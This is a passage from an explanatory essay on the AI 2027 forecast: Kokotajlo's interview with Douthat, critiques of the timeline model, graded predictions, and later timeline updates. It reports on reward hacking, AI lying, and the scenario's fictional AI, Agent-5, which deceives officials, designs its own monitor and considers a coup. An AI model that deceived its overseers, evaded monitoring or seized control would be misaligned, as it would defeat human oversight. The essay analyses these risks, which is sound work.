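He told Rodriguez that if Elon Musk can build things twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk, and so at least four times as fast as the others. He and his co-authors guessed about five. When she asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would delay things, he said, "Enormously. That's why it takes a whole year." He argued that wartime planners had faced similar obstacles, so the historical record already reflects them.

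That answer is fair about red tape but weaker on everything else. The factor of five comes from a loose comparison between a few exceptional managers and their rivals, and better management cannot shorten every delay equally. Douthat's range seems at least as reasonable for plumbers. Accepting it would change little in the rest of the forecast, because in Kokotajlo's sequence the AIs become superintelligent inside data centres before the world outside has changed much.

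Douthat then raises hallucination, AI's tendency to make things up. The Times had just reported that newer models were better at mathematics but hallucinated more, and he wonders whether such trade-offs might limit how far AI can go. Kokotajlo says that most hallucinations are mistakes, and that he uses "lie" only when there is evidence that the AI knew a statement was false. He then turns to "reward hacking", where an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. He is glad this has appeared early because companies have a couple of years to fix it. His distinction between mistakes and lies is useful, but he never really explains why mistakes would not hold AI back.

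Kokotajlo comes closer to an answer when they discuss consciousness. Douthat suggests that an AI able to stand outside its own thinking might stop hallucinating, but might also be more likely to form its own view of its destiny and wipe people out. Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher, distinguishes what an AI can do from whether it has inner experience. If consciousness means being able to reflect on how one might be wrong, he says, AIs will probably acquire it, because companies will train them on tasks that require it. He thinks most philosophers would say such systems probably have real experiences too, but admits this is controversial. An AI could carry out every step of his scenario without feeling anything, but the scenario does depend on training getting rid of the mistakes, which he assumes and does not show.

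Douthat's broadest doubt is about how much intelligence can achieve. An AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency is impressive, he says, but it cannot take total control of a democracy. Kokotajlo "completely" agrees that each case needs its own analysis, then returns to wartime factories. *AI 2027* has a better reply. It avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and says its plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, officials give Agent-5 power because it is useful and because they fear China. Douthat's doubt applies more strongly to Kokotajlo's claims about weapons. Kokotajlo tells him that to think superintelligences could not undermine nuclear deterrence within a year is "sticking your head in the sand", but offers only guesses, such as laser arrays, about how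 they would do it.

Kokotajlo says least about Douthat's objection that people often prefer to deal with other people. Douthat expects many customers to stick with a human plumber if the robot is only a little better, and says he would still hire a human research assistant even though the best AI models may already be better in some ways. Kokotajlo replies that this is hard to predict and that "we'll find out how fast things go when the time comes". Douthat could have pushed further, because the same preference weakens the claim that displaced workers would have nowhere to go. People might keep paying for human carers, teachers or musicians long after machines could do the work. But customers' preferences would not slow an AI company automating its own research, or an army buying drones.

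Douthat observes that governments rarely act on a danger until it has hurt people. He wonders whether anyone who wants limits on AI should hope for a deadly accident caused by an ordinary AI mistake. Kokotajlo will not hope for that, but agrees that people regulate better after harsh experience. With an AI takeover, though, he says that "by the time it's already happened, it's too late". Scientists can study a small version of the problem in chatbots caught lying, but those lies kill nobody, so governments are unlikely to respond. His scenario suggests that even a public scandal might not be enough. The leak about Agent-4 leads to protests abroad, subpoenas from Congress and a new oversight committee, but in one of the two endings the committee still votes to continue.

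### Whether more time would help

Near the end of the interview, Kokotajlo says it would not matter much politically if the economy took five years to transform instead of one. If the superintelligences spent all five years deceiving the White House and the companies, everyone in charge would think things were going well. He concedes that five years would be better than one, but asks, "how would you turn the situation around?"

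He has a point if the AIs are already superintelligent and nobody can detect the deception. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 largely designs the system that monitors it, so people would learn nothing from another four years of reassuring reports. Officials would also have more time to become dependent on its advice.

Even so, a slower transformation would help more than Kokotajlo allows. In the scenario, Agent-5 decides against an open coup in December 2027 because people could probably still shut it down. If robots took years longer to replace human workers, people would keep that power for longer. The United States would hold at least one presidential election during those years, so the alliance he describes between the White House and the companies might not last. Scientists outside the companies could also improve their methods for detecting lies. None of this would guarantee that people shut the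 AIs down, but the AIs would have many more chances to make a mistake.

Kokotajlo clearly believes that extra time would be worth much more before anyone built a superintelligence than afterwards. He tells Douthat he wishes there were more time to fix lying in current models, and in the hopeful ending a few months of extra research make the difference between survival and extinction. His co-author Thomas Larsen has since argued for a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes him in a report on a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". That is compatible with what Kokotajlo told Douthat, because the plan would slow the development of AI itself, whereas the obstacles Douthat raised, such as zoning boards and stubborn customers, would slow only its use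 afterwards.

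## How AI 2027 was received and how its forecasts have fared

The day after the interview came out, Douthat explained why he took the forecast seriously in a New York Times newsletter, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025). He wrote that he was not moving his family to an Alaskan bunker and did not expect the future to match AI 2027 exactly. His only evidence that the forecast might be right was that AI had repeatedly improved faster than many observers expected, and that aggressive predictions, including Kokotajlo's from 2021, had tended to be better guides than cautious ones. He also thought slower progress would still bring milder versions of the same problems, with people feeling obsolete and some great disaster possible if AI systems ran amok. Finally, he thought it worth knowing that many of the people running the AI industry share these radical visions, even if they are deluded.

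Vice President J.D. Vance had apparently read AI 2027. Douthat interviewed him in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, an episode released on 21 May 2025. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance told him, though he had not listened to the podcast. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. A LessWrong post, *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, reproduces the exchange.

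### The dispute over the timeline model

One of AI 2027's research supplements used a computer model to estimate when superhuman coders would arrive. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published the most detailed criticism of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

Part of the model extrapolates "time horizons", a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters thought the version titotal objected to most was about 40% likely. In that version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.7.

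These shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, then *n* doublings take T × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) / *a* months. This never exceeds T / *a*, which here is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within that time, wherever it started. As titotal pointed out, an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

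The 10% figure was a judgement, but the original model treated it as certain. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* argues only that the forecasters had very little evidence that progress would follow such a curve, not that it could never do so.

Eli Lifland, the AI 2027 co-author who did much of this modelling, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He acknowledged several mistakes, including that the team had circulated a graph that did not show a typical run of the model, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty. He defended the curve by arguing that task length probably becomes easier to extend when tasks are very long, so going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one day to ten. He also said the corrected model still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, with medians of 2029 and 2030.

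AI 2027 presented its dates as more rigorous than they were, and titotal was right about the mathematics. The criticism showed that the model rested on judgement but did not show that the judgement was bad, so 2027 may still have been a reasonable guess.

A related complaint was that none of the authors thought 2027 was the median year. They had named the scenario after their modal year, the one they thought most likely, and their medians were later. The two can be far apart because AI progress could stall for decades, while the earliest possible date is today. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), for example, gives Lifland's August 2026 forecast for AI automating coding as a 10% chance by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance only by October 2070. With a range like that, the most likely year will usually come well before the median.

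Setting the story in the single most likely year is defensible, since a scenario needs dates, but it was bound to mislead people who knew only the title. Kokotajlo was open with Douthat about the difference between the story's date and his own guess, which had moved to 2028 in large part because of the team's own modelling.

### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

AI 2027 contained enough numerical predictions for its authors to assess its accuracy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added a note raising the figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

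The forecasts varied considerably in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that models would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, including one that AI assistants able to order a takeaway would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to become widely used.

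The grade depends partly on how the authors combine the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. The grade also depends on which curve is used for comparison. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had mistakenly published in the graph titotal criticised.

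AI 2027 appeared in April 2025 and put the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the coder would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months and arrive in November 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo did a similar calculation at 65% for the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario spreads over 2027, and got late 2027 to mid-2029.

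This rescaling ignores changes in speed, which the scenario is largely about. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the stretch to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But if AI automation starts to speed up research earlier or more strongly than in the scenario, progress in 2027 could be faster than the slow pace of 2025 suggests.

AI 2027 was unusual among forecasts of this period in somewhat overestimating the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. AI 2027 erred in the same direction as the company leaders, so the record so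 far supports Douthat's argument for listening to aggressive forecasts.

### How Kokotajlo's own dates moved

Kokotajlo's dates are hard to compare because he has forecast different milestones at different times. The "superhuman coder" of AI 2027 had to do a human coder's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The later forecasts use an "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" comes later still, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

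| When he gave it | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The scenario's timetable in general | Around 2028 |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Median November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

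*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress on METR's measure. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months, so the forecast was still sensitive to the kind of choice titotal had criticised.

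By August the authors had a method that relied less on time horizons. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. That part would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall median forecast was six months before that.

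The starting value is uncertain. A METR experiment had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join. Anthropic employees surveyed in April had reported an average uplift of 4. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between the two results, since he had reason to suspect that the first was too low and the second too high.

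### Why he moved to 2027 in November

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, a level close to superintelligence. They cited a METR report as the biggest single reason.

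METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They measured progress with the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

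Lifland and colleagues turned this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. They estimated that this put the world five months ahead of AI 2027. That reversed part of the February grading, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. The speed-up from AI matters more for an intelligence explosion than benchmark scores or revenue do.

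The speed-up surprised even Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team. Less than three months earlier, his version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The model may have been wrong, or the measurement may be too high.

The measurement may be unreliable. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence involved tasks with clear answers, which may not be a good guide to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

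Lifland and colleagues projected from the new figure in several ways. Most of the simple methods gave a date between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. When they kept their existing model and selected only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. That date deserves the least weight, because it comes from the fastest few per cent of runs of a model they had just concluded was wrong. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

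Zvi Mowshowitz also took METR's estimate seriously but did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the default. By contrast, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company had just told investors it might meet that threshold imminently. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

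### The sceptics' replies

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, then changed his mind. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report is about automating AI research, and that people who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to superintelligence. A superhuman AI researcher might still lack the data to master law, management or other work outside AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction but thinks the evidence strongly favours earlier automation of AI research and moderately favours an intelligence explosion afterwards.

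Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. He calculates that if experimental computing had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. He thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In that case AI would still be an indirect cause, but the company would have to keep buying chips at an unusually high rate to sustain the pace.

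Tadepalli also disputes how much faster Anthropic's researchers say they work. In the company's informal Slack polls, the reported speedup had reached 12-fold by October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that even a 7-fold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, which he thinks its staff would reject. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best current models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. He converts that into a speedup of about 1.3-fold.

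The 98% figure is a good reason to distrust the polls. The OpenAI comparison is weaker. GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding model, so the survey leaves out whatever help researchers were getting from AI at that level. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compares AI 2027's forecasts with data from inside AI companies. He finds that the forecasts imply time horizons at 80% reliability more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google record on their own work. For the best models in September, projections from METR's benchmarks gave about 27 hours, while Naam's figures for real work were roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

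This is the most direct evidence against using benchmark horizons to predict when AI can replace researchers. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, the company METR studied, because Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam criticises it for. AI with short horizons could still greatly speed up research while people break up the work and check it. Short horizons are stronger evidence against the claim that companies will soon be able to do without those people.

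Before METR's report came out, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late November. Erdil explains in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that they differ mainly over whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. He puts the chance of a large acceleration of that kind within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for when all work will be automated is 2040.

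In the debate, Kokotajlo was less certain than his team's headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". He called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and said it might come in 2028 or 2029. Patel had expected a sharper argument. Both men thought even Erdil's lower probability was high enough that society needed a serious plan.

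### From forecasting to recommending

Kokotajlo had presented AI 2027 purely as a forecast, but by August 2026 the AI Futures Project had also published "AI 2040: Plan A" and proposals for regulating American AI companies. The November update went further and called for an immediate pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, across the industry. It said an international agreement should follow and referred readers to "AI 2040" for that step.

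Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such a model, and perhaps the model itself. The 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so if governments or companies took the advice to do so, nobody would find out whether the date had been right.

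Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but according to Patel, he and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence is going to require a global treaty. Eighteen months earlier, Vance had told Douthat he doubted that America could pause, because of how China was likely to respond.
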